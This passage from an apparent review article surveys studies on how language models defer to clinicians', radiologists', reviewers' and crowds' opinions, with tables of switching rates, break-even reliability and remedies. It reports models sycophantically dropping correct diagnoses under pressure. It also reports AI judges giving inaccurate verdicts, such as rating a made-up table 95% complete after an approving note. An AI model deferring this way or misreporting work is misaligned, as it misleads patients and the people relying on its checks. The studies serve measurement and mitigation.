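| Death | 77.8% | 25.9% | 11.1% | 32.1% | 5.3% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, the share fell with each step up in severity, so most models filtered out some of the worst advice, though GPT-4o filtered out very little. Judging from the percentages, only 27 of the 246 suggestions were in the death category, so Gemini's 11.1% represents three suggestions.

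The last column is much lower because models often repeated a suggestion in some answers and not in others. One of the remedies Lopez and colleagues tested, a majority vote over repeated answers, relies on this inconsistency.

The models would have made some of these suggestions without seeing the colleague's plan. Reading the plan raised the average share of harmful suggestions in a single answer by 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o, but by about half a point at most for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o was therefore mainly repeating the colleague's suggestions, while most of the steps in Gemini's column are probably ones it sometimes recommends unaided.

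### When the clinician argues back

In a second experiment, Lopez and colleagues continued the conversations in which a model had listed the right diagnosis, and asked it to choose the single most likely one. A clinician then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a wrong one if it had chosen correctly. Each argument in the table below came with five supporting points consistent with the case.

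| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis after a correct argument | Switched to a wrong diagnosis after a wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

The middle column is the correction rate, and the right-hand column is 100% minus the resistance rate. A doctor learns almost nothing when GPT-4o switches to the doctor's view, because it does so nearly every time. GPT-5 with high reasoning switched about four times as often after a correct argument as after a wrong one, so a switch is some evidence that the doctor is right. However, it also rejected almost three-quarters of the correct arguments.

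The researchers tried wrong diagnoses that the journal's authors had found hard to dismiss, ones the authors had ruled unlikely, and ones that only an inexperienced doctor would consider. A more plausible diagnosis should sway a model more, and all the configurations except Llama yielded most often to the first kind. Even so, GPT-4o gave up a right answer for the third kind 78.5% of the time.

When a clinician gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis instead of just asserting it, some models gave up more of their right answers and others gave up fewer. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up 16.5% after a bare assertion and 45.7% after a reasoned argument. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 73.9% after a bare assertion to 42.9% after a reasoned argument. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a smaller drop, from 44.2% to 33.9%, and the difference disappeared when it had a large budget for reasoning.

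Lopez and colleagues suggest that these Claude models may examine an argument critically but treat a bare assertion as an authoritative judgment. There is a case for this, since a doctor who just says "it's lymphoma" may have felt a swollen gland that the chart doesn't mention, while a doctor whose five reasons all come from the chart seems to have little evidence beyond it. Whether that justifies switching three times out of four depends on how often doctors who give no reasons are right, which the model had no information about.

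### Why more reasoning means less movement

Without reasoning, GPT-5 had a correction rate of 86.4% and a resistance rate of 54.3%. With high reasoning, the correction rate fell to 26.3% and the resistance rate rose to 93.8%. The experiments don't identify the cause, but two explanations are plausible.

The clinician's arguments used findings from the case that the model had already read. A model that has worked through those findings before choosing a diagnosis gains less from their repetition, so it has good reason to change its answer less often. It may also keep an answer because it has already committed to it, as Gemma did when it could see its first answer. Either mechanism would reduce both helpful and harmful changes.

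Reasoning would improve GPT-5's calibration only if it made the model better at telling correct arguments from wrong ones. One measure of this is the ratio of its odds of switching after a correct argument to its odds after a wrong one. Without reasoning, the odds were about 6.4 to 1 and 0.84 to 1, a ratio of 7.5. With high reasoning, they were 0.36 to 1 and 0.066 to 1, a ratio of 5.4. By this measure, reasoning did not help GPT-5 distinguish the arguments, and mainly made it less likely to switch after either kind.

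The comparison is rough because the errors in the two settings were on different cases. The errors that remain after long reasoning are probably on the hardest cases, and a correct argument may be less convincing when the case is misleading.

Whether the extra reluctance helps depends on who is usually right when the doctor and the model disagree. The following figures apply the switching rates above to disagreements in which one of them is right.

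| Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right | GPT-5 without reasoning ends up right | GPT-5 with high reasoning ends up right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 80% |
| 40% | 67% | 67% |
| 70% | 77% | 47% |

A hospital whose specialists are usually right in such disagreements would do better with the setting that defers to them more. But reasoning also raised the share of GPT-5's unaided lists that contained the right diagnosis from 75.5% to as much as 82.5%, which leaves fewer disagreements in which the doctor is right.

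Reasoning had a clearer benefit in the first experiment, where the clinician supplied a list and didn't press the point. It cut the points GPT-5 lost to the mistaken clinician from 10.4 to between 1.7 and 4.4. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost between 1.6 and 4.9 points and didn't consistently improve as its reasoning budget grew. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with versions trained to reason, and found that reasoning didn't protect against the biases.

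### Who gives the opinion

The models in these experiments now have successors, and the worst performer, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus alongside GPT-4o. They used 308 five-option exam-style questions and added a sentence saying that a particular clinician had chosen one of the options.

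When the clinician's answer differed from its own, Sonnet 5 switched to it 3.5% of the time for a medical student and 14.4% of the time for a specialist. It is reasonable to give the specialist more weight. But correct answers from a student lowered Sonnet 5's accuracy by 4.2 points from its unaided 80.8%, while correct answers from a specialist raised it by 8.8 points. Sonnet 5 seems to have treated the student's choice of an option as evidence against it, which would make sense only if students chose an option more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The drop is about 13 questions, so some of it may be chance.

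The researchers also put invented track records in the prompt. In the most extreme one, the physician had been right in all nine previous cases and the model wrong in all nine. Sonnet 5 then adopted a correct answer from the physician in 69.5% of the cases it had got wrong, and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 11.1% of the cases it had got right. With no track record, the figures were 32.2% and 1.6%.

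Zhu and colleagues treat this as evidence that models are easy to persuade, since the model never saw the nine cases. But if the record was true, Sonnet 5 should have followed the physician in nearly every disagreement, and it did so in only 16.6%. It may have had good reason to discount the record, because a model that gets four in five such questions right would almost never miss nine in a row.

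Explanations influenced GPT-4o more than rank did. A specialist who gave only the correct answer fixed 36.4% of its errors, while a medical student who also gave a valid explanation fixed 58.0%. In a separate test in which GPT-4o answered first, a wrong answer with no title or explanation overturned 1.2% of its right answers, and a plausible but false explanation raised this to 31.2%. GPT-4o had written the false explanations itself, which may have made it unusually likely to accept them.

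That 31.2% is also far below the 97.0% that Lopez and colleagues found for the same model. The journal's cases are harder than exam questions, and GPT-4o had no answer options to choose from.

Some features of the source affected the answers without any evident justification. Qwen3.7-plus switched to a differing answer 6.2% of the time when it came from a physician from the United States and 3.4% when it came from a physician from Cameroon, although the prompt gave no information about either physician's competence.

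*ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a wrong diagnosis affects models more when it is attributed to clinicians than to people with no medical training. Seven models read 1,035 cases in instalments and gave a diagnosis. The researchers then attributed the same wrong diagnosis either to experienced clinicians or to the user's medically untrained neighbours. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' version than after the neighbours', by 4.6 to 38.2 points. The two versions also differed in other wording, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5-mini with only the source changed. Its accuracy was 64.9% after the clinicians' opinion and 71.8% after the neighbours'.

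A reader with good judgment would also give the clinicians' opinion more weight, but the size of the gap in some medical models is harder to defend. On the medical exam cases, MedGemma-27B, a Google model specialised for medicine, scored 64.2% with no opinion, 60.3% with the neighbours' opinion and 25.7% with the clinicians'. The clinicians' unexplained claim therefore made it lose most of the correct answers it had reached from the full case alone. Medical training may have taught such models that clinicians are usually right, but Fang and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after that training.

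The models could also decline to give a diagnosis but seldom did. When GPT-5-mini switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after receiving the clinicians' input, the wrong diagnosis matched the clinicians' 87.9% of the time.

Clinicians influenced the models more when several of them agreed. Fang and colleagues described a panel of five clinicians split between the right diagnosis and a wrong one. As the number who favoured the right one rose from one to four, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 90.0%. In a small test on 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 96.0%. Counting votes is sensible if the five judged independently, but the prompt gave no information about whether they had.

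The way the votes are presented can matter as much as the count. With one clinician in favour of the right diagnosis and four against, Qwen3.8-27B scored 46.0% when it read a one-sentence summary of the votes and 63.8% when it read five separate statements. Models also differ in how much a supposed consensus affects them. *HALF* (2025) reports that a cue suggesting agreement on a wrong answer cut DeepSeek V3's accuracy on medical questions by 19.9 points, while o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, lost an average of 1.9 points across several kinds of misleading cue.

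### Judgments in the wording of a note

A doctor can imply a judgment about a patient without stating it. Writing "still has 10/10 pain" records a complaint, but a doctor who writes that the patient "is insisting" the pain is still a 10 also hints at not believing the patient. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how such hints affect nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

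The researchers wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, but left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. Each model chose one of four plans, which they scored from 0 for the least responsive care to 100 for the most comprehensive. For a sickle cell pain crisis, for example, the plans ranged from ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, to a high dose of the opioid hydromorphone.

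All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatising notes. Altering a single sentence produced a significant change, and the effect grew as more sentences were altered, up to seven. It was much larger than the effect of changing the patient's race, gender or age. Expressions of doubt reduced care the most, and the reduction was largest for patients with fibromyalgia. No laboratory test confirms their symptoms, so a model has little independent evidence to weigh against the writer's doubt.

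The study shows that models pick up implicit judgments, but it can't show exactly how much of the shift in their answers was excessive, because there is no confirmed right answer to compare them with. More intensive care isn't always better, and a doctor who has examined the patient might have a reason for doubt that the note leaves out. Some of the paired sentences also differ in content as well as tone. One neutral note says that a patient "typically requires opioid pain medication" during a crisis, while the stigmatising version calls him "narcotic dependent", which is a clinical claim.

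There are still good reasons to think the models moved too far. Huang and colleagues chose these conditions because earlier research had documented clinicians' prejudices about them, such as the unfounded suspicion that people with sickle cell disease are seeking drugs. An opinion from a source with a known bias deserves less weight. Seven sceptical sentences by one writer are also closer to one opinion than to seven. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning reduced the effect in the models the researchers retested, but did not remove it.

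### Errors that resemble deference

Some errors that researchers call anchoring in language models don't involve another person's opinion. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered questions about real cancer notes and explained its reasoning. Reviewers found errors in 23.1% of its answers. Most were reasoning errors, most commonly confirmation bias and anchoring, and they often accompanied recommendations that departed from treatment guidelines.

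The 23.1% measures how often GPT-4 misread or misused a note, so it doesn't show how strongly a doctor's opinion influences the model. Kenaston and colleagues used "anchoring" for any mistaken step that put too much emphasis on a single piece of information. They also removed the assessment and plan, where doctors record their conclusions, from the prostate cancer notes they used to test their classification of errors.

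A newer model made a similar mistake based on its own guess, so hiding a colleague's opinion would not have prevented it. In one case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a patient was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, drugs that can protect people with weakened immunity from infection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred that the patient had HIV and diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The patient had lymphoma, and the drugs were consistent with earlier chemotherapy or a transplant.

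Nadkarni and Omar, in *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, compared models with people on another kind of misleading detail. In one case, a 22-year-old man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The intended answer is an ordinary respiratory infection. A second version adds that he returned from Nigeria about a week earlier, which brings malaria to mind. Forty-seven clinicians, some of them medical students, and 22 models chose the most likely diagnosis from the same four options. The two groups had 21 such cases in common.

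Without the extra detail, the clinicians answered correctly 86.3% of the time and the models 90.9%. With it, the clinicians chose the tempting diagnosis 27.8% of the time and the models 84.9%. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose it 59.4% of the time. The researchers switched off reasoning in all the models, so current assistants in normal use might do better.

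A trip to Nigeria is raw data, and it makes malaria more likely. The study's evidence on whether it makes malaria the most likely diagnosis is weaker than it first appears. Clinicians agreed with the intended answer 86.3% of the time for the versions without the detail, but only 54.6% of the time for the versions with it. The standard for those versions therefore rests mainly on the judgment of the physicians who reviewed the cases.

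The models may also have treated the task as catching a dangerous disease. Across the full set of 100 cases, the three strongest models chose the tempting diagnosis in 50.7% of the cases with the extra detail. That rate fell to 25.6% when Nadkarni and Omar told the models to give priority to common causes and the whole presentation, and rose to 73.5% under an instruction to avoid missing rare or serious diseases.

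## When a written opinion contradicts an image

In radiology, the evidence is an image and the earlier opinion about it is usually text. An AI can check a colleague's report against a chest X-ray only if it uses what the X-ray shows.

A vision-language model joins a language model to an image encoder, which typically divides the image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers like the ones the language model uses for words. The model predicts its answer from a single sequence that combines the image and the text, but nothing forces it to use the image. If the words alone usually predict the right answer in training, the model can do well by learning to rely on them.

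Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested vision-language models on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A version of Google's MedGemma that received only the questions got 55.3% right, more than two of the five models that also received the X-rays. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the answer was always yes, because it answers yes to nearly everything.

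The researchers also replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the right answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med answered yes whatever the image. The three models that did use the image changed only about half of their originally correct answers. A classifier that saw no text changed only 59.5% of its originally correct answers, so weak image reading, and not only the text, must be part of the reason.

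### Swapping the text and swapping the image

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested models on chest X-rays paired with contradictory text. They asked eight models whether each of 1,000 X-rays was abnormal. Half were normal, and half had exactly one of five abnormalities. In one test they kept the X-ray but took the text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In another they kept the text and swapped the X-ray. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

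| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with its own text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-ray only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text swapped | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| X-ray swapped | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The last two rows are close to a single result. Both swaps pair an X-ray with a text that gives the opposite diagnosis, and the answer counted as right is the one that matches whichever input wasn't swapped. GPT-5's answer matched the text about 82% of the time in both tests, so its 0.82 after the X-ray swap means that it usually gave the wrong answer for the X-ray it was shown. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

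The negative flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the input changes. Restrepo and colleagues report rates from 0.313 to 0.660 when the text was swapped (0.619 for GPT-5) and from 0.020 to 0.155 when the X-ray was swapped. The measure resembles 100% minus the resistance rate, except that these models' initial inputs included the matching text.

The rates for swapped text look too low for that definition. Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.17, so at least 66 of every 83 right answers became wrong, a rate of about 0.80. The reported rate of 0.660 is consistent with a share of all cases, not just those first answered correctly. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) calculated the rate that way in an earlier study, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*.

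### What the text contained

The 2026 paper sometimes describes the text as the radiology report, which records what a radiologist saw in the X-ray, and sometimes as the "clinical indication/history", which normally gives the reason for the scan. A report is a prior judgment about the image, whereas an indication such as "short of breath, possible fluid" mixes data and suspicion. The 2025 study used radiology reports, after removing uncertain labels. The 2026 texts probably contained many of the radiologists' findings too, since a reason for a scan would rarely predict its result 83% of the time.

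The labels used as the right answers came from CheXpert, software that assigns findings to an X-ray based on the radiologist's written report. This favours the text, because a radiologist's mistake can appear in both the text and the label. In *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), a radiologist checked labels of this kind against 240 X-rays and overrode 26 of the labels (10.8%).

### Whether the models trusted the text too much

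GPT-5 had good reason to prefer the text. Suppose its errors in reading the text and the X-ray are independent, and each reading is equally accurate for normal and abnormal cases. The likelihood ratio is then 4.9 (0.83/0.17) for a conclusion from the text and 2.0 (0.67/0.33) for one from the X-ray. When the two conflict in ordinary use, the text is right about 71% of the time.

An ideal observer with only these two yes-or-no readings would follow the text in every conflict. It would score 0.83 on ordinary cases, as GPT-5 did, and 0.17 after the text swap, because the researchers made the text wrong every time. GPT-5's fall to 0.18 shows that it gave the text far more weight than the image, but not that this weight was too large for ordinary use.

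There is some evidence that GPT-5 and Gemini neglected the X-ray in the ordinary cases. An accuracy of 0.67 is an average over clear and unclear X-rays, and some texts are vaguer than others. A model that sided with the image when the X-ray was clear and the text was vague should have beaten 0.83, but both models scored 0.83 with or without the X-ray. However, the possible gain may have been small, and labels taken from reports could hide part of it.

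Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence. In the calculation above, a conflicting X-ray should lower confidence in the text's conclusion from 83% to 71% without changing the answer. The 2025 study measured confidence in six open models and found that it matched accuracy less well after a text swap. But even a well-calibrated reader would look overconfident in a test where a normally reliable source is always wrong.

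### Earlier reports about other things

In a separate test, Restrepo and colleagues placed up to five earlier reports, written by GPT-5 for the test, before the current X-ray and its text. The reports covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a chest X-ray that contradicted the current one. If the current X-ray was abnormal, the earlier reports were all normal, and vice versa.

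The strongest models were largely unaffected. With five reports added, GPT-5's accuracy went from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini's from 0.86 to 0.85, and their negative flip rates never exceeded 0.028. LLaVA 1.5's accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.66, and MedGemma 1.5's from 0.85 to 0.71.

GPT-5 and Gemini could evidently tell an old knee report from a current chest report. That skill is useful for reading a long medical record, but it isn't evidence that they relied on the X-ray, because the current text was still there and agreed with it. One of the five reports was in fact relevant, since a chest X-ray from a few months ago can help a radiologist see what has changed.

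### Correct and misleading notes on the same X-ray

Lee and colleagues' experiment gives a better measure of a written opinion's influence, because it first records each model's answer from the X-ray alone. Ten models each chose one of 12 findings for each of 240 X-rays. A radiologist then wrote misleading notes, earlier reports and indications that pointed to a plausible but wrong finding.

On average, a misleading preliminary note overturned 78.1% of the answers that a model had got right from the image. In 85.3% of those cases, the model switched to the finding in the note. Misleading earlier reports overturned 60.9% of right answers, and misleading indications overturned 45.6%. Some of these changes reflect instability in the models' answers, since the patients' genuine indications also overturned 31.3%.

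The experiment also included correct notes, which the radiologist prepared from the actual report on each X-ray. This makes it possible to calculate each model's break-even reliability, above which the notes improve its accuracy.

| Model | X-ray only | With a correct note | With a misleading note | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 11.7% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 10.4% | 31% |
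| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 10.8% | 33% |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% | 40% |

Notes from a radiologist who was right only half the time would still make all four models more accurate, because the models read X-rays badly. Guessing among the 12 options would score 8.3%. A model that read X-rays better would need more accurate notes to benefit. The commercial models also used minimal reasoning and had to reply with a single letter, so they might do better in normal use.

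In a small follow-up, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to prefer the image whenever the text disagreed with it. Misleading notes then overturned 41.1% of its right answers instead of 76.7%. An instruction that only named the image as the primary evidence had almost no effect, much like the one Restrepo and colleagues tried. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat the test with correct notes. For a model that gets 30% of X-rays right by itself, always preferring the image would usually be a mistake.

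### A confident statement beside an exam question

Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested ten models on 400 four-option questions in the style of radiology board exams, half of them text only and half with an image. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports the models' average accuracy with a neutral prompt and with three misleading ones.

| Prompt | Text questions | Image questions |
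|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| A suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Some of the difference between the two columns is reasonable. If a model's errors and an expert's are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the model should adopt the expert's answer whenever the expert is more accurate. With an expert who is right 75% of the time, the model should therefore adopt the expert's answer on the image questions and keep its own on the text questions.

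That argument can't justify the whole drop in accuracy. A hint that the sophisticated answer is better contains no expert's judgment of the case, yet it lowered accuracy on image questions almost as much as the expert-like statement did. The models seem to have followed nearly any hint when they had an image to interpret, and they scored well below the 25% expected from guessing.

Dietrich and colleagues tried two remedies. In a "bias audit", they told the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering, which raised accuracy by 5.6% on text questions and 15.8% on image questions. In the other, they showed the model one example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer and asked it to avoid the same error, which raised accuracy by 4.0% on text questions and 24.9% on image questions. Neither remedy brought accuracy back to its original level. They measured these gains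 only with misleading prompts.

Models aren't always easier to sway on images than on text. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 cases with images and 100 in text. When the prompt included a wrong diagnosis attributed to a specialist, average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 35.5%, with no significant difference between the two kinds of case. This may be because these models, unlike Dietrich's, were about equally accurate on images and text to begin with.

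The models' stated confidence averaged 76.7% after the specialist's wrong diagnosis, more than double their accuracy, and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A doctor could not have used it to tell when a model had merely gone along with the specialist.

### Checking a report against the image

An AI could also examine the earlier opinion itself by looking for errors in a finished report. Lotfinia and colleagues included 696 questions of this kind, about whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray. In 576 of them, the sentence contained a planted error.

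Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B scored about 29 percentage points higher than the version of MedGemma that saw no images. But 83% of the sentences were wrong, so a model could score well by rejecting most of them. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, removes that advantage, and on this measure neither model did significantly better than MedGemma without images. In a separate comparison on 200 cases from the wider study, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

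*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) splits error detection between two models. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings without seeing the report. A small language model, RAD-LINTER, then compares the report with the scores and flags any disagreement. For example, if the classifier gives a high score for fluid around the lung but the report reads "no effusion", RAD-LINTER should flag the contradiction.

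To make sure the checker needed both inputs, Cheng and colleagues paired each of two reports with each of two sets of scores. Every report and every set of scores appeared once in a matching pair and once in a conflicting one, so a checker that looked at only the report or only the scores would be right 50% of the time. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that used keywords and rules, and 52.7% for the same language model before its special training.

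The 98.5% measures agreement with automatic labels on artificial pairs, not the share of real reporting errors that RAD-LINTER would catch. Its language model never sees the X-ray, so if the classifier is wrong, a correctly detected conflict will point to an accurate report. Cheng and colleagues therefore want a clinician to review every flag. The system detects a conflict between a report and an image but doesn't decide which to believe, whereas GPT-5 chose the text.

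### Pathology slides

The dermatopathology trial tested human readers. No published study appears to have run a similar test on a vision-language model, by giving it a tissue slide with a pathologist's correct or incorrect diagnosis and measuring how much each diagnosis changed its answer.

Related work suggests that text would strongly influence a model's answer. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) reports that most of 17 models gave the same diagnosis whether they were shown a whole slide, the diseased area alone or a blank image. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46.9% and 53.5% of questions about slides correctly without seeing the slides.

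How much a slide helps a model depends on the question. In *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 54% without the slides and 58% with them on one set of questions, but the slides added 30 points when it had to identify the type of cancer. A pathologist who reviewed 28 of GPT-5's attempts at harder diagnoses found that it sometimes stuck to its first guess and reinterpreted contrary findings to fit.

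Two other studies cover parts of the missing experiment. *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation* (2026) found that models were much more likely to reach the right diagnosis when given a written description of the tissue. This covers the half of the experiment in which the written opinion is correct. *EviPathBench* (2026) comes closest to report checking. The model receives a pathologist's written finding and four images of tissue, and must choose the image that the finding describes. One of the four always fits, so the model never has to decide that the pathologist was wrong.

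## Reviewer comments, data labels and crowd forecasts

In code review, paper review, data labelling and forecasting, a model may also receive a colleague's verdict alongside evidence it can assess. In most of these fields, researchers can find out who was right more easily than in medicine, by running a program's tests, asking an expert to relabel an item or waiting to see whether a predicted event happens.

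### Code that someone has already reviewed

Developers increasingly use language models to check whether an AI agent has completed a task, and the checking model may receive an earlier reviewer's comment along with the work. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested how such a comment affects four models that could run code, query databases and open files. The models judged about 980 finished tasks, including 500 from SWE-Bench-Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported bug in real software. Automatic checks established whether the agent had succeeded at each task.

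Each model judged every task three times without a comment, and the majority answer counted as its verdict. It then judged the task three more times with a comment saying that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite verdict. The comment was therefore right exactly when the model's original verdict was wrong. The break-even figures below assume that a comment agreeing with the model would not change its verdict.

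| Model | Right with no note | Correction rate | Resistance rate | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 65% | 62% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 33% | 89% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 46% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 42% | 72% | 62% |

If every note were wrong, Opus would fall to 47.0% and Sonnet only to 66.8%. But with a reviewer who is right 80% of the time and makes independent errors, Opus would rise to 83% and Sonnet to 80%. Brown and colleagues also calculate that Opus would lose 14 points if the notes contradicted all its verdicts. Such a reviewer would be right about only 24% of the tasks, so the 14-point loss is a poor guide to ordinary review.

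An earlier approval made the models miss faults. On SWE-Bench-Verified, approving notes reversed 36% of the models' correct rejections, while rejecting notes reversed 21% of their correct approvals. On the other four sets of tasks, rejecting notes had the larger effect. In one database task, an agent had to analyse the records of about 300,000 employees but made up a 12-row table instead. Without a note, the judging model made 30 checks, queried the real records and rated the task 25% complete. With an approving note, it stopped after 11 checks and rated the task 95% complete.

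More often, the two Claude models ran the checks and then overrode the results. In one case, a model confirmed that an agent had copied all 200 customer records into a database, then marked the work as failed because the expert had done so. Brown and colleagues attribute 67% of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75% of Opus's to this pattern. A count of 200 records is close to conclusive, so the expert's unexplained verdict should have prompted at most another check.

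The models gave less weight to reviewers who sounded unsure. A note from someone who had only skimmed the work and thought it might be incomplete reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for a note from the confident expert. Sonnet was also influenced much less by a request to check for faults than by a statement that they were present. When a note stated that a failed piece of work contained every fault on a list, Sonnet marked 65% of the faults it had previously left unmarked. It marked 22% when the note said that an expert had flagged the same faults and that someone should verify them.

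In a separate comparison, Brown and colleagues told Sonnet not to defer to any earlier verdict. With that instruction, wrong notes reversed 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%, but correct notes fixed only 12% of its errors, down from 30%. If Sonnet alone is right on about 75 of 100 tasks and a reviewer is right on about 80, with independent errors, the reviewer's notes would give Sonnet 3.3 more correct verdicts without the instruction and 1.7 more with it.

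Small models can respond to endorsements in odd ways. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) gave Qwen3-4B pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty, with a label on the first. On bug repairs, describing the first program as a revision edited for correctness raised accuracy from 74.4% to 84.0% when that program was correct, and lowered it from 79.8% to 67.5% when it was faulty. A label saying that 90% of developers preferred the first program's style made the model slightly less likely to choose it, even though a style's popularity is, if anything, weak evidence that the code works. Qwen gave a usable verdict only about 44% of the time, so these figures may not be representative.

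The value of a real approval can also change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, while the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. If the code was no better, the later approvals were weaker evidence of its quality. But the agents may have improved, and approval rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

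### Papers that someone has already scored

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 98 health research papers that specialists had scored from 1 to 4 for a British university. Each paper had two to four reviewers, and the study treated their rounded average as the correct score. The models reviewed the papers with and without that score in the prompt. Including it made the models' own scores more accurate in all seven combinations of model and prompt, by 6 to 20 percentage points. The accuracy of the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, rose from 63.9% to 84.4%.

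To test for copying, Preiss and Yang also supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn for each paper. The models' final score matched the supplied one 31.9% of the time, close to the 25% expected if they ignored it and always gave a paper the same score. But the models may have accepted plausible scores and rejected implausible ones. Most of these papers deserved about a 3, so a supplied 1 would have been easy to reject.

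The written reviews suggest that a model could adopt a lower score without finding the reasons for it. Reviews covered about 24% of the weaknesses the specialists had raised when the supplied score led a model to correct a score that was too high, compared with 20% when the model kept the high score. An author would get a more accurate score but learn little about what the specialists objected to. Because the supplied score in this comparison was always right, we can't tell from this study how much damage a mistaken reviewer would do.

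The order in which a model reads reviews can affect its decision. *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimated how much each review contributed to the final decision on each of 50 papers. The first review had a weight of 0.255 when GPT-4o decided and 0.193 when human committees decided. Coming first doesn't make a review more accurate, so the extra weight looks like anchoring, although 50 papers is a small sample.

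Human reviewers influence one another too, but it is hard to say how much. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that reviewers for a large machine-learning conference disagreed less after they could read each other's reviews and the authors' replies. The study had no comparison group of reviewers who hadn't read the other reviews, so the authors' replies may have persuaded the reviewers instead.

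### Labels that may be wrong

A model that audits a dataset may repeat the labels it sees. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) uses this tendency to test subjective labels, such as the emotion in a message. The researchers put an item and its human label among the examples in a prompt, then ask the model to label the same item. Because the model could easily copy the human label, they treat that label as doubtful if the model gives a different one. They can then discard the human label or replace it with the model's. The method probably catches absurd labels better than plausible mistakes, because a model is more likely to copy a wrong label that seems reasonable.

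An audit can avoid this problem by using answers that models gave without seeing the labels. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys in tests of AI models. Item response theory uses many test-takers' results to estimate each one's ability and each question's difficulty. If able models do unexpectedly badly on a question, its answer key may be wrong. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, the figure was 95%.

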